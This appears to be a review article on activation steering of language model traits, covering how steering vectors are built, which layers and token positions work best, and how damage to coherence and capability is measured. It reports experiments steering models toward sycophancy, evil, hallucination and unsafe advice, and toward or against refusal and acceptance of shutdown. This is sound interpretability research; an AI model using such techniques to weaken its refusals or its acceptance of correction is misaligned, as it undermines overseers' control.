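# Choosing layers and token positions when steering a language model's traits

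## What is trait steering, and where can it be applied?

Trait steering changes how strongly a language model shows a disposition, such as sycophancy or warmth, by altering the model's activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output. Steering doesn't change the weights, which are the parameters learned in training, so an operator can switch it off at any time.

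In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented Meta's Llama 2 with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its view. When they added a vector for sycophancy to the model's activations, it wrote that this was a great idea. When they subtracted the same vector, it politely declined to recommend the diet and warned about sugar, calories and fat.

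An operator must choose the layers and token positions at which to add the steering vector. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model used in many of these experiments, has 28 layers, so a 200-token answer gives 5,600 combinations of layer and answer token, before counting the prompt. Published results differ on which combinations give strong control over a model's trait with little harm to the rest of its behavior. Most of those results come from open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Steering requires direct access to a model's activations, which a company's public interface does not normally give.

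### How a transformer processes text

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each token keeps its own running vector through all the layers. This vector is called the residual stream and typically has thousands of entries.

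A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward network) works on each token separately. Each part reads the residual stream and adds its output back. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and writing h(ℓ) for the stream as it enters layer ℓ and m(ℓ) for its value halfway through, the update is:

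m(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + Attention(h(ℓ))

h(ℓ+1) = m(ℓ) + MLP(m(ℓ))

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. From each token's vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of every token j up to and including i, using the score qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, then adds up the values in those proportions. The key therefore affects how much attention a token gets, and the value is what the token contributes. Because a token never draws on the ones after it, information flows only forwards in the text.

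The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then writes the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input. Later tokens cannot change earlier ones, so the software stores the earlier keys and values for each layer in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. Hugging Face's *Caching* page describes how the model computes a query for each new token and compares it with the stored keys. Everything the answer takes from the prompt passes through this cache.

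### The steering vector

The intervention itself is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream of one token at one layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The formula assumes that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving along the direction brings out the concept. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*.

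The usual way to find v is the difference in means. Collect a set T of examples that show the trait and a set N of examples that don't, record the activation h(x) for each example x at the chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/|T|) Σ h(x) over T − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over N

Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. For a question about diets, a sycophantic answer gives (2, 1, 0) and a candid answer gives (0, 1, 1). For a question about a poem, the sycophantic answer gives (4, 3, 2) and the candid one gives (2, 3, 1). The sycophantic average is (3, 2, 1) and the candid average is (1, 2, 1), so the difference is v = (2, 0, 0). The second entry of v is zero because that entry follows the topic, which both answers in a pair share. The third is zero because the sycophantic answer's third entry is one lower than the candid answer's in the diet pair and one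 higher in the poem pair, so this noise averages out. The diet pair alone would have given (2, 0, −1).

Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (1, 4, 2). Adding v with α = 1.5 gives (4, 4, 2), and with α = −1 it gives (−1, 4, 2). Only the sycophancy entry changes. Real vectors never isolate a trait this cleanly. If the sycophantic answers were also reliably more cheerful than the candid ones, the subtraction would leave cheerfulness in v too.

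Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* under the name activation addition. They used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations of one from those of the other, and added the scaled result at the start of the user's prompt. With steering, the prompt "I hate you because" led to a declaration of love instead of an insult. Panickssery and colleagues objected that one pair gave unreliable vectors, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs and named this contrastive activation addition. Their pairs were multiple-choice questions that differed only in the answer letter at the end.

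### The persona-vector recipe

Most recent work on traits uses a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which automated the writing of the contrasting prompts. Of the papers that reuse the method, *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes it most fully. The method starts with five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). One prompt in each pair induces the trait and the other suppresses it. The model then answers 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, each under all ten prompts, for a total of 200 answers.

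The next step is to filter the responses, because a model told to be sycophantic doesn't always comply. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used the recipe to study grading and answer-writing in schools, and kept an answer only if a judge model scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) instead keeps a pair only if the trait-inducing side scores at least 50 and the other side scores below 50.

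The operator then runs the surviving answers through the model again, records the residual stream at every layer, averages over all the tokens of each answer, and takes the difference in means, which gives one vector per layer. *SYNC* (2026), a method for choosing steering layers during use, argues for averaging over the answer because a persona belongs to the whole response rather than to any single token.

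Later users have changed details to suit their models. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applies the recipe to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and takes the average over only the tokens after the reasoning. *PERSONA* (2026) reports vectors for Llama-3-8B built from contrasting prompts written by different language models, including small open ones, and the vectors still controlled personality regardless of which model wrote the prompts. That is reassuring, because the recipe would be much less useful if it depended on prompts from one proprietary model.

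### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

A steering method can extract its vector at one token position and add it at another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the extraction and injection positions. This notation is worth copying because papers often mention one position and leave the reader to infer the other.

Wu and Henriksson compute three versions of each vector, using the average activation over the prompt, the average over the answer, and the activation at the last prompt token. They steer with the answer average. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a safety evaluation of models with assigned personalities, uses vectors for the Big Five personality traits computed at the last token of each sentence in 200 matched pairs. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, both reads and adds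 its vectors at the last prompt token.

| Work | Vector read from | Vector added to | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | a short pair of prompts | start of the prompt | from a search, usually 6 to 24 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | the answer letter | every token after the prompt | 13 in Llama 2 7B |
| Izawa and colleagues | average over answer tokens | every answer token | 20 in Qwen2.5-7B for most traits |
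| *Steering Awareness* | last prompt token | last prompt token | about two-thirds of the way up |
| Gao and colleagues | just before the answer letter | just before the answer letter | about three-quarters of the way up |

The token position a vector is read from can determine what the vector represents. Gao and colleagues built vectors from NormBank, a set of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the options lettered A, B and C in that order. They then kept the vector fixed and shuffled the letters, so that A stood for normal, B for expected and C for taboo. Averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering still raised the score of the old target letter relative to the old source letter by 3.07 on a log-likelihood scale, while the score of the intended meaning fell by 0.97. The vector mostly represented a letter. The effect appeared mainly at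 later layers, and on another data set, Social Chemistry 101, the vectors followed the meaning instead. The problem isn't universal, but it is a reason to prefer the persona-vector recipe for traits, since free-form answers contain no option letters.

### The operator's other choices

The choice of layer has the most research behind it. Wu and Henriksson use the middle layer for all seven of their traits. Researchers usually steer one layer, but an operator can also steer several, each with the vector read at that layer.

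Within a layer, the vector can be added to the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output, or the output of a single attention head. Izawa and colleagues compare all four. By the update equations above, adding a given vector to the attention output is the same as adding it to the residual stream halfway through the layer, because the model then sums the two. But the vector itself depends on the site it is computed from. A difference in means from the residual stream includes whatever all the earlier layers added there, while one from an attention output includes only what that sublayer contributed.

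The steered positions are the tokens whose activations receive the vector. Full-sequence steering acts on every token of the prompt and the answer. Prompt-only steering acts only on prompt tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steer as few as four of them, two at each end of the prompt. Prefix steering, which Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose in *One Token Can Be Enough*, starts at the last prompt token and stops after a small fixed number of tokens. It starts there because a model predicts each token from the position before it, so steering only answer tokens would leave the first word of the answer unchanged.

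If the steering strength α is too small, the text doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the text becomes unusable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls as α grows, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. Layer normalisation probably explains part of the damage at high strength. The model rescales the residual stream before each sublayer, so a very large αv makes everything else in the stream tiny by comparison.

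The strength of steering depends on the length of the vector as well as on α. Wu and Henriksson use α = 2 with the raw difference in means, whereas the vectors in *Persona Non Grata* have length 1. In the toy example, where v has length 2, rescaling it to length 1 would halve the size of the added vector at the same α. Values of α from two papers can therefore be compared only after checking the lengths of the vectors. According to Bao and colleagues, finding a good value also takes hundreds of sampled answers for each vector.

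### Why one addition reaches so far

When a vector αv is added to the residual stream at one layer and one token, it persists through the later layers at that token, because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives this as the basic reason that steering works. Each later layer takes the altered sum as input and computes a different output, so the final vector at that token contains αv plus all the changes it caused in those layers. The outputs of earlier layers at that token are unchanged.

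Steering one token can also affect later tokens. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally states that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions, and that attention moves information between tokens. Above the steered layer, the steered token's keys and values are computed from the altered stream and stored in the KV cache, where every later token can use them, including tokens that never received the vector. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions and with the rest of the context held fixed, changing one existing token's activation gives exactly the attention-head output that an extra prompt token would have given. Their proof covers one layer at a time, not a whole model.

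Steering also affects later text through the words already generated. If it changes one word of the answer, that word becomes input for everything after it and passes through every layer, from first to last.

There is direct evidence that the cache can carry dispositions. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to show various behaviours, then had the original model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model never did. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. Sycophancy also transferred, but skills such as extracting records in JSON did not.

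The effect of steering therefore depends on where αv is added. After the last layer, no attention remains to spread the change to other tokens, so adding αv there amounts (normalisation aside) to a fixed bonus for the same words in every context. It affects later tokens only by changing which words come before them. A vector added near the bottom passes through nearly all of the model's computation, at this token and every later one, so it has far more ways to bring out the trait, but also to disturb something else.

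## How is the damage measured, and when can two settings be compared?

Strengthening a trait usually harms something else in the model's behaviour. The choice of layers and tokens matters largely because some choices do less harm for the same gain. To show that one layer is better than another, researchers need a measure of the harm and some assurance that they steered equally strongly at both layers.

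### Kinds of damage

The most visible damage is a loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate each answer from 0 (not valid English) through 50 (confused and rambling) to 100 (a clear grasp of the question). In one example, they gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt that called for jokes, asked it how to recycle household items, and added a humour vector at increasing strength. With no steering, the model wrote a usable list padded with jokes, which scored 78 for coherence. At α = 1, jokes had crowded out the advice and the score was 46. The score fell to 11 at α = 1.5 and to 0.3 at α = 2.5, where the answer consisted mostly of the word "like". The same strength can do less damage with a different trait. With a passion vector, a social media post still scored about 85 at α = 1.5.

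To check the judge, Izawa and colleagues showed three people 60 pairs of texts and asked which text in each pair was more coherent. They agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time. But each pair contained one text that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30, so the check shows that the judge can distinguish coherent text from badly damaged text. It doesn't establish that readers would notice a difference between 88 and 82.

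Other tests look for damage that a coherence score may not reflect:

| Damage | Common test | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | MMLU | multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects |
| Lost reasoning | GSM8K | school mathematics problems in words |
| Lost instruction following | IFEval | instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit |
| Less natural text | perplexity | how badly a model predicts each next token |
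| Shifts in untargeted traits | trait scores for other dispositions | a judge model or classifier rates the same answers |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers use it in two ways. Izawa and colleagues compute the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered model's answers to measure how unlikely those answers are without steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computes the steered model's perplexity on fixed passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, to measure how much steering has harmed its predictions. Because the two methods measure different effects, a rise in one perplexity can't be treated as equivalent to a rise in the other.

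In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write more toxic summaries. The summaries also became more negative in sentiment, which is an untargeted shift. Steering for negative sentiment did not make the summaries noticeably more toxic.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest set of tests, with 15 measures that include social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The ranking of steering methods changed with the kind of damage measured, so a claim that a setting does "the least damage" is incomplete without the name of the test.

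### Blind spots

Izawa and colleagues compared several of these tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). They steered the residual stream at one layer. MMLU accuracy changed by less than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but only after coherence had begun to collapse. Perplexity was no better at detecting the damage. In Qwen it rose by similar amounts whether they added or subtracted the vector, although adding it reduced coherence much more. One likely reason is that a model stuck in a loop writes very predictable text, which has low perplexity.

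Amplifying a trait broke the text at lower strengths, and more abruptly, than suppressing it did. Izawa and colleagues argue that this is because subtracting an "evil" vector moves the model towards the helpful text it normally writes, while adding one moves it towards text it rarely writes. So an operator who finds that α = −2 is safe has learned little about whether α = 2 is safe.

MMLU misses much of the damage because it usually requires only a very short answer, which leaves little room for errors to build up. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) had models reason in writing before answering 171 MMLU questions, and most of the missed damage then showed up in the scores. Steering lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 46.3% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Coherence, scored out of 5, fell from 4.57 to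 2.24 and from 4.95 to 3.89, respectively. Answers with coherence near 1 were right only 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for those near 5.

The results of Sprejer and colleagues are hard to compare directly with those of Izawa and colleagues. Sprejer and colleagues steered with Goodfire's Auto Steer, which adjusts several features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many interpretable parts), rather than with a trait vector. They also counted answers without the required answer tag as wrong, so some of the measured drop in accuracy comes from formatting errors. Even so, a stable MMLU score on short answers is weak evidence that a steered model can still think through a problem.

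Coherence scores can also be misleading, because a judge will catch repeated words but may pass a fluent summary with an invented fact. Izawa and colleagues' coherence prompt is ambiguous about invented facts, since it reserves 100 for answers without hallucinations but also tells the judge not to mark an answer down for being incorrect. Braun and colleagues found both kinds of damage when they steered summaries in thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models first invented facts that suited the trait, such as cheerful details that were not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steering direction. Sentiment steering led to more invention than readability steering did, and larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly degraded smaller ones.

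### What happens as strength rises

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured strength curves for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, grouped into personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They added each vector at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated every answer for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

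The trait score rose at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. Past the peak, then, stronger steering does more damage and produces less of the trait. In the humour example above, the trait score likewise rose from 88 without steering to 91 at α = 1, then fell to 56 at α = 2.5, where the output was mostly the word "like" repeated.

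Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a mechanism for the damage at high strength. As the steering strength α increases, the probability of most words rises and then falls, matching what they proved for their simplified model, but the few words most strongly tied to the steering direction keep gaining. At very high strength those few words get nearly all the probability, which would produce the repetition that Braun and colleagues saw. The useful range of α lies between the strength at which related words gain and the strength at which those few dominate. Where this range falls depends on the prompt, so any single strength is a compromise. The theory treats a concept as a fixed set of words, which suits pirate talk better than sycophancy.

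Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the model in its prompt what to be. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting the same model, but average coherence across all 50 behaviours was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The three-point gain in trait score hardly makes up for that loss of coherence. The average may include some very high steering strengths, in which case it overstates the loss at a well-chosen strength.

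Bas and Novak's ranking of the five groups is less secure than the shape of the curves, because two of their results are hard to reconcile. In the strength experiment, personality traits peaked lower and decayed earlier than stock characters did, but in the comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and stock characters 67.1. Every number also comes from a single layer, and Bas and Novak say that other behaviours may be easier to steer at other layers.

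### Why one fixed strength misleads

The simplest layer sweep adds a vector at each layer in turn with the same α. But the norm (length) of the residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds its output, so raw strengths aren't directly comparable across layers. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that the norm grew exponentially with depth in every model it examined, with different growth patterns even among models of the same family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that norms also grow with model size, so raw strengths don't carry over from a small model to a large one either.

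The same steering vector can be a much larger fraction of the residual stream at one layer than at another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a typical norm of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 15 would be 20% of that norm at layer 22 but only 8% at layer 24. If a sweep found that steering at layer 24 had a weaker effect, the smaller relative push might be the only reason. At length 40, the figures would be 53% and 21%, and the ranking might reverse, with steering at layer 22 producing gibberish while layer 24 worked well.

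Raj corrects for this with a relative strength:

η = |α| m / r

Here m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average norm of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. If m = 10, r = 100 and α = 2, then η = 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. Raj studies seven behaviours and first rescales their vectors at each layer to the average length of the seven, so that α = 1 adds a vector of the same length for every behaviour at that layer.

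Using one value of r for a whole layer assumes that activations within a layer have similar norms. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) supports the assumption, at least for the last token of a text. In the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation of the norms was at most 8.5% of their mean, and across eight models it was at most 14.6%. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the assumption by scaling the push to each token's own norm, and tests strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

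Relative strength gives researchers a common unit for comparing layers, but the same relative strength can do more damage at one layer than at another, so they still have to measure the damage at each. *Look Before You Steer* multiplies the steering coefficient by the layer's activation norm, so the same coefficients should have produced the same relative push at layers 22 and 24. But coherence collapsed at layer 24, which is 92% of the way up the model. The paper attributes the collapse to the absolute push, which was about 2.5 times larger there.

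### Frontiers and the coherence-constrained score

A fairer comparison sweeps the strength at every layer and sets the resulting curves side by side. Each strength gives one point, with a coherence score and a trait score. Suppose a layer gives these three points (coherence first):

(95, 20), (88, 50), (82, 70)

Each setting has more of the trait and less coherence than the one before, so all three are on the control–damage frontier. A fourth setting at (85, 45) would not be, because (88, 50) scores higher on both. If one layer's frontier lies above another's throughout, that layer is better at every level of damage. If the frontiers cross, the better layer depends on how much damage the operator will accept.

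Izawa and colleagues summarize a frontier as one number. For each coherence level c between a floor and a ceiling, they take the highest trait score among the settings with coherence of at least c, then average these scores. The floor is 80, below which they consider text too damaged to use. The ceiling is the highest coherence that every frontier in the comparison reaches.

With the three points above and a ceiling of 95, the calculation has three parts. For c between 80 and 82, all three settings qualify and the best trait score is 70. Between 82 and 88 the best is 50, and between 88 and 95 only the mildest setting qualifies, with 20. The widths of these ranges are 2, 6 and 7, so the score is:

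(2 × 70 + 6 × 50 + 7 × 20) / 15 = 38.7

The 38.7 summarizes the whole trade-off and is not the trait score of any single setting. Mild settings weigh heavily in it. Raising the trait score of the mildest setting from 20 to 30 would increase the result by 4.7. A new setting at (81, 90) would increase it by only 1.3, even though an operator who wanted a strong trait might much prefer that setting.

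The ceiling also depends on which other layers are being compared. If one of them never exceeded a coherence of 90, the ceiling would drop to 90 and the same three points would score (2 × 70 + 6 × 50 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 48. Such scores can therefore be compared within one table but not between papers.

Yang and colleagues compare whole strength curves. For 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, they plot an equal-weight average of eleven kinds of damage against the strength of the target concept. Damage generally grew with control. No activation-steering method gave more control than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. At low strength, some vectors slightly improved unrelated test scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. So mild steering can shift abilities in either direction, depending on what else the vector contains.

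Their targets are concepts from a feature dictionary, not dispositions, and they steer at layer 20 in both models whenever a method uses a single layer. That is about 77% of the way up the smaller model and 48% of the way up the larger one. Their curves are good evidence of how methods differ at that layer, but not of whether steering at another layer would have done less damage.

### Choosing under a damage budget, then retesting

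If researchers draw a frontier and pick the best setting from the same data, they will also tend to pick a setting whose score was partly luck. Raj's protocol separates choosing a setting from testing it. It covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours that include sycophancy, refusal and acceptance of correction or shutdown. The trait measure is the probability that the model gives to the trait-matching answer of two.

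1. Build a vector for each behaviour at every layer by difference in means, from examples that serve no other purpose.
2. Choose the layer on behaviour alone. A first scan steers every layer at α = 1 and α = −1 and finds the layer with the largest gap in the trait. A finer scan then tries strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around it, and selects the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.
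3. Choose the strength at that layer under a capability budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The protected tests are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). A strength qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within the budget on all three. The strongest qualifying effect on the trait wins, and if no strength qualifies, the model stays unsteered.
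4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new questions. A setting survives if the trait still moves in the intended direction, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and all three capability tests stay within budget. A failure never leads to a second choice.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases for each budget.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Survived the retest | Survival rate | Share of all 56 cases |
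|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj's survival rate leaves out cases in which the protocol chose no steering. At the 1-point budget, the tightest, that excludes 32 of the 56 cases. Of the 24 settings that did steer at that budget, 23 still moved the trait on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the capability budget. Over all 109 distinct settings, the average gain in the probability of the trait-matching answer was 0.125 when Raj chose the settings and 0.124 on the retest.

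Some settings probably fail the 1-point budget only because of sampling noise. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 5% of 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that the tightest budget is sensitive to sample size, which makes the 3-point result more informative.

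The capability losses Raj measured are also hard to reconcile with the steady MMLU scores that Izawa and colleagues reported. In Llama 3.1, which both studies used, MMLU was often the test closest to exceeding Raj's budget. One possible reason is that Raj reads the vectors at the position of the answer in a two-choice question. Gao and colleagues showed that vectors from such positions can partly represent an answer letter, and steering towards a letter would directly interfere with a multiple-choice test like MMLU.

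To check that the gains came from the trait direction and not from a general disturbance, Raj tested 20 control vectors of each of three kinds for every setting. The first kind pointed in random directions and had the same length as the real vector. The second was made from the same examples with the trait labels randomly swapped. The third and strictest kind also pointed in random directions, but was scaled to disturb the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The average gain was 0.124 for the real vectors and no more than 0.014 for any kind of control in any model. Results for individual settings were less clear-cut, and in Llama 3.1 only 53% of settings beat nearly all of their label-swapped controls.

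Under the 3-point budget, performance still fell on tests that were not protected. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63%. The rise in perplexity correlated strongly with relative strength η (rank correlation 0.82), which is good evidence that η is a useful measure of dose. The GSM8K figure is rougher because it rests on 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear decline individually. But it agrees with Sprejer and colleagues, who found that tests requiring written reasoning reveal losses that short multiple-choice tests miss.

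Free-form writing exposed other problems. A judge model rated open-ended answers for the trait from 0 to 4. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, with an average of 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering for it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered for or against it. Twelve of Llama 3.1's steered answers were still running after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed them and their matching answers before the judging, so the averages leave out some of the worst damage.

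The protocol also fixes the layer before damage is measured, so layer and strength are never chosen together. Suppose steering at one layer can raise the trait by 0.30 if accuracy falls by 6 points, but by only 0.10 if accuracy may fall by at most 3. Steering at another layer raises the trait by at most 0.20 but lowers accuracy by only 2 points. The protocol would select the first layer for its larger effect and end up with a gain of 0.10, although the second layer offered 0.20 within the 3-point limit. Similarly, the first scan compares all the layers at α = 1 and α = −1, not at equal η, so a layer where those values happen to be a weak push may never reach the finer scan.

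## Which single layer gives the strongest control?

The strongest layer for steering a trait usually lies between about 40% and 70% of the way up the model. Steering near the bottom or the top has much less effect. Researchers largely agree on this but disagree on the best layer within that range, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they ran their sweeps.

### What the sweeps found

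*PERSONA* reports a sweep of Qwen2.5-7B at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. At each layer, it adds the vector read from that layer with strength 1.0. The sweep covers ten trait poles, the high and low ends of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for each trait from 0 to 100.

| Layer | Depth | Average of ten poles | Careless | Nervous | Outgoing | Calm |
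|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 49.4 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 96.1 |
| 5 | 18% | 50.5 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 36% | 53.0 | 9.0 | 17.2 | 56.5 | 96.5 |
| 15 | 54% | 56.9 | 15.6 | 19.5 | 65.6 | 96.3 |
| 20 | 71% | 71.4 | 84.4 | 45.5 | 84.4 | 96.5 |
| 25 | 89% | 56.7 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 63.9 | 96.5 |

Layer 20 had the highest score for eight of the ten poles. The exceptions were "calm" and "dependable", which scored above 93 without steering, and no layer changed either score by as much as a point. "Self-interested" barely responded at any layer, rising from 7.7 to only 10.7 at layer 20. *PERSONA* attributes this to safety training. The ranking therefore depends on about six poles, all of which scored highest at layer 20. Without "careless", layer 20's lead over layer 15 shrinks from 14 points to 8.

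Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) ran a much larger search in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They steered 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters at every layer, towards and away from each Big Five trait. They raised the strength step by step until the answers' average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level, or until more than 5% of answers fell below 90% of that level. They measured strength in units of half the distance between the average activation for the trait and the average for its opposite, calculated separately at each layer.

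Blas and colleagues tested the models with a 120-item multiple-choice personality questionnaire and with open-ended questions about what the model would do in situations such as seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog. On the open-ended questions, steering generally worked best near the middle layers, across models and traits. In Google's gemma-3-12b-it, which has 48 layers, the best layer for raising openness was 26, at a strength of 8 units. That is four times the full difference in means, so a sweep that stopped at 1 or 2 units would have missed this setting. The small model gemma-3-1b-it had almost no usable settings, and they left it out of their later analysis.

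Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied layer and strength together when steering Qwen2.5-14B, which also has 48 layers, toward giving unsafe advice. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad medical advice, took the difference between its average activations on unsafe and safe answers, and added that vector to the original model at every token. They tried seven strengths from 1 to 8 and measured the share of answers that a judge model labeled unsafe. Steering at a middle layer produced the highest rates, while steering at early or late layers often produced few unsafe answers. The pattern held for medical questions, which resembled the ones behind the vector, and for questions in other domains.

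In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B at layer 16 for most traits, but at layer 20 for humour in OLMo and for impoliteness in Apertus. They chose these layers from earlier findings and adjusted the strength to keep the text coherent, so their results show that steering at these layers works but not that they are the best layers. The persona vectors moved the trait score 3 to 10 times as much as random vectors of the same length.

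*The Steerable Self*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares three ways of steering the Big Five personality traits in small Llama models. Adding a difference-in-means vector raised judge scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither adding a direction taken from a trained classifier nor removing a direction from the activations changed behaviour reliably, although they shared the same peak layers. Choosing a good layer therefore doesn't guarantee control if the method is wrong.

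The table below converts the layers to relative depth and adds three from work described earlier.

| Work | Model (number of layers) | Layer | Depth | Basis for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (32) | 13 | 41% | multiple-choice questions |
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 15 | 47% | one layer for all 50 behaviours |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B (48) | middle | about 50% | sweep of layers and seven strengths |
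| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B (32) | 16; 20 for humour | 50%; 63% | earlier findings and coherence |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Apertus-8B (32) | 16; 20 for impoliteness | 50%; 63% | earlier findings and coherence |
| Blas and colleagues | gemma-3-12b-it (48) | 26 | 54% | sweep of all layers, openness only |
| *PERSONA* | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 20 | 71% | sweep of five layers at one strength |
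| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 20 | 71% | stable effects, no published sweep |

These percentages are approximate because some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, which shifts the result by about 4 points in a 28-layer model. The rows are also not independent, since researchers often borrow a layer from earlier work. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) criticises this habit because most methods assume a fixed layer, such as layer 18 in Llama models, for every prompt and concept. I would give the three sweeps in the table much more weight than the borrowed layers.

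### Why the ends of the model do worse

The usual explanation for weak steering in the early layers is that the trait isn't yet a stable direction there. The residual stream still mostly represents individual words and their immediate context, so a difference in means may capture the vocabulary of the trait-showing answers instead of the trait itself. In the last layers, the trait may be a clear direction, but few layers remain to turn the change into text that fits the question, so the vector acts almost directly on word probabilities.

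The weak results are well supported. Mukherjee and colleagues tried strengths up to 8 at early and late layers, and Blas and colleagues kept raising the strength until the text broke down. Too small a push is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the weak results. *PERSONA* tested only one strength, so its sweep can't rule that out. At layer 5, its average score was just 1.1 points above the unsteered model's, which could mean that layer 5 is a poor place to steer or that the push was too small.

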